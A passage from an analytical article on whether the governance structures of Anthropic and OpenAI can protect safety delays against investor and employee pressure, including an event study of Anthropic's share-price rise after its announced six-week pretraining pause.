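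Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita nevertheless told NPR that in a fight over an important safety decision, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". thezvi reads the prospectus similarly. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on special matters but no claim on profits. Each employee's votes depend mostly on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have pledged many shares may care more than most about the company's mission, but a high share price also means more money for the causes they support.

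Each Anthropic founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them more than $2 billion. NPR puts the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' stakes, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.

Owning shares can also make people more careful, because a disaster could make the shares worthless. This works best when people can't sell soon, since those who plan to sell soon have a good reason to care about the price at that time. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and as many as 303 million more restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches*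 (2026).

### What happens if managers bypass the rules

Few outside shareholders could sue to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year, and must keep that much until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares trustees own.

At the end of November, 10% of the whole company was worth about $142 billion. The required stake is smaller, because Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, but it is probably still worth tens of billions of dollars. Investors who first bought shares at the listing can't qualify before November 2027, long after Anthropic would have released any model in dispute.

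The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement separately. Since the founders control the Class F share and strongly influence the company, the trustees would probably have to bring any case against the founders.

These limits apply only to enforcing the trust. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also lets investors with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. But Delaware law protects directors who make an informed, reasonable decision without a conflict of interest, so a shareholder would struggle to win a lawsuit over a judgment call about testing.

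California's SB 53 provides a more direct penalty, a fine of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its published safety framework. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the embarrassment would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

What would happen inside the company is still unclear. Sharma urges investors to ask who ensures that managers get the required approvals before proceeding, and how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. Anthropic does better on the authority test because it has at least named the people who decide.

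### OpenAI's foundation and the removal of Altman

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. Under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation. Those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on matters of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt a release.

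OpenAI's formal arrangement meets the authority test more clearly than Anthropic's, because a committee outside management can stop a model directly. Whether the committee has used that power depends on whether it or OpenAI's managers decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. It owned about 26% of the company after the 2025 restructuring, so a costly delay could leave it with less money for its charitable work. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board, which made it harder for one board to check the other.

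OpenAI's history shows that formal power may have little practical effect. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

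The dispute wasn't about a delay. A law firm that later reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development. Money may have influenced the staff, who were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many were probably also loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had explained so little.

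Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt. If they replaced the chief executive over a release, the founders might try to dissolve the trust by a vote, and employees could threaten to join a rival even if the vote failed. But employees might instead side with the trustees, since many joined because of the company's reputation for safety. To survive such a conflict, a board would need to explain its reasons quickly and convincingly, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

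### What Anthropic delayed in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November was the first public test of Anthropic's structure since the listing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. The company therefore moved pretraining from November to January. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

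Anthropic didn't withdraw any existing models, though some headlines made the delay sound like a product withdrawal. Scripps News ran *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Nolan's headline also referred to a paused release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, found that Anthropic still listed Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 1 December, and that nothing in the essay suggested it would remove or change them.

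The confusion is understandable, because Amodei also disclosed other restrictions. Anthropic had put off the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model until it had done more tests.

### Why the share price rose

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, which added about $190 billion to its market value. It is tempting to conclude that investors like caution. Economists would check with an event study, which separates a company's own news from movements in the whole market. They calculate

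abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's return. α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share responds to the market. Researchers estimate both from past trading, often over 100 days or more. Anthropic had traded for only six days, so its β is a guess.

According to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.45% on 30 November. If α is zero, Anthropic's abnormal return was about 14.4% with a β of 1 and about 13% with a β of 2. The market's rise therefore explains little of Anthropic's gain.

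Whether an abnormal return of 14.4% is unusually large depends on the typical size of that share's abnormal returns. It would be extraordinary for an established company whose abnormal return is typically about 2% in either direction. If Anthropic's is typically 8%, which is plausible for a new listing, the rise was less than twice the typical size. Anthropic's shares had also gained roughly 11% on the previous trading day, without any announcement of a delay.

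An event study also works only if the news arrives at a known time and nothing else important happens. The table shows the day's trading, using prices from the German market report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) and EconoTimes' account of premarket trading.

| New York time | Event | Price | Change from Friday's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:53 a.m. | EconoTimes reports early trading | Above $94.60 | More than 3% |
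| 9:07 a.m. | Axios first reports the essay | – | – |
| 9:30 a.m. | Market opens | $96.71 | 5.3% |
| During the day | Highest price | $108.99 | 18.6% |
| 4 p.m. | Market closes | $106.45 | 15.9% |

Nolan reported a rise of roughly 7% at the open, but the opening price implies a rise of 5.3%. More than half of that rise came before *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news for Axios, though some traders may have seen the essay first. Two-thirds of the day's gain came after the open. Investors needed time to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words, but traders usually react to a simple headline within minutes, so the slow climb suggests that other factors also pushed up the price.

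There were several candidates:

- **Index inclusion.** MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, added Anthropic at the close that day, and those funds had to buy shares. The German report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) confirms the timing. But investors knew about the change in advance, and joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). (Nasdaq announced Anthropic's own entry to that index only on 3 December, so it can't explain the earlier jump.)
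- **A recent low.** The shares had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, well below the $83 listing price. By Friday's close they had already recovered by 24%. 정 attributes part of Monday's rise to bargain hunters, which is plausible but hard to prove.
- **Policy proposals.** The same essay called for laws that would slow every frontier developer. Investors may have liked the prospect of rivals having to wait too. An event study can't separate two pieces of news that arrive in one document.
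- **Research rumours.** Nolan reported weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown. Reuters did report that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, according to 정. Shares in four cybersecurity companies rose by between 8% and 12%, which a delay at Anthropic wouldn't easily explain.
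- **Revenue speculation.** *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions talk that November sales had beaten expectations. Anthropic had published no such figures.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4%, about 8.5 percentage points less than Anthropic's gain. Alphabet is a poor comparison, though, because it owns part of Anthropic and competes with it, so the delay itself may have affected Alphabet's shares.

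Investors are unlikely to have seen the delay as a disaster, because the other news would then have to have been worth more than $190 billion. Beyond that, an outsider can't tell what caused the rise, as *Anthropic-Aktie* sensibly concludes.

### Why this was an easy test

A pretraining delay is a weak test of earnings pressure because it wouldn't reduce revenue until much later. Anthropic can keep selling its current models while it waits. Rojas reports that Amodei also said continuing smaller-scale research would recover "some (but far from all)" of the time.

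Suppose the next model would add $10 billion a year to profit. A six-week delay would then cost about $1.2 billion, less than 0.1% of what Anthropic was worth that evening. The day's rise in market value was more than 150 times that cost. Even if every investor had understood the cost, its effect would have been too small to detect in such a volatile share price. Losing customers permanently to a rival would cost far more, but no investor could yet tell whether that would happen.

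Anthropic also had little chance to disappoint investors, because it had not yet reported a quarter's results as a public company. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* expected the quiet period for analysts to last until about 14 December, so analysts were only beginning to publish the usual forecasts that a company can meet or miss. Amodei gave no date for the decision, so Anthropic may have made it while it was still private.

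Critics doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic could also check whether the pause was real.

Nolan describes a wider loss of trust among people who work on AI safety. Several prominent safety researchers had left Anthropic in recent months, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed. To those critics, a six-week delay may look small compared with a strategy of staying at the frontier. thezvi points out that Amodei promises to stop if he ever concludes that Anthropic can't build AI safely but hasn't explained how he would find that out, and a short delay doesn't solve that problem.

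Defenders point out that the delay came with other sacrifices, including moving model builders to safety work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that a short delay makes more sense for Anthropic than stopping. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, a good outcome becomes less likely if Anthropic alone stops. The probabilities are only illustrative, but someone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals might for this reason want it to slow down without falling behind them.

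Both readings fit what outsiders can see. Amodei's decision shows that Anthropic's chief executive can order a delay and that investors won't necessarily punish him for it, but not whether anyone could have ordered it against his wishes.

Anthropic also presents its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI. Amodei hasn't published a threshold for deciding in January whether to extend the delay, so if he starts training on schedule with the security work half finished, it will be hard to say he broke a rule.

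### A delay that misses a revenue target

A proper test would involve a finished model that Anthropic needed to sell. Suppose it had told investors to expect $20 billion of revenue in a quarter, including $3 billion from the new model. A rival has just released a better one, customers are leaving, and the shares have fallen below $83. The Frontier Red Team then asks for 90 more days before release, and the chief executive refuses.

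The trust's directors would have to decide whether to overrule him, knowing that the company would miss its target, pay more interest on some of its debt, and probably lose more of its market value. Employees' own wealth would shrink. That would give the founders a reason to reconsider the trust and the staff a reason to help them.

If Anthropic waited anyway, and the people who had insisted on waiting kept their jobs and influence, that would be strong evidence that its structure can protect a delay. If it released the model, outsiders would need to know why, because the extra tests might have been unnecessary, as they were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by whether the company disclosed its evidence, answered the warning in writing before the release, and did not retaliate against the person who gave it.
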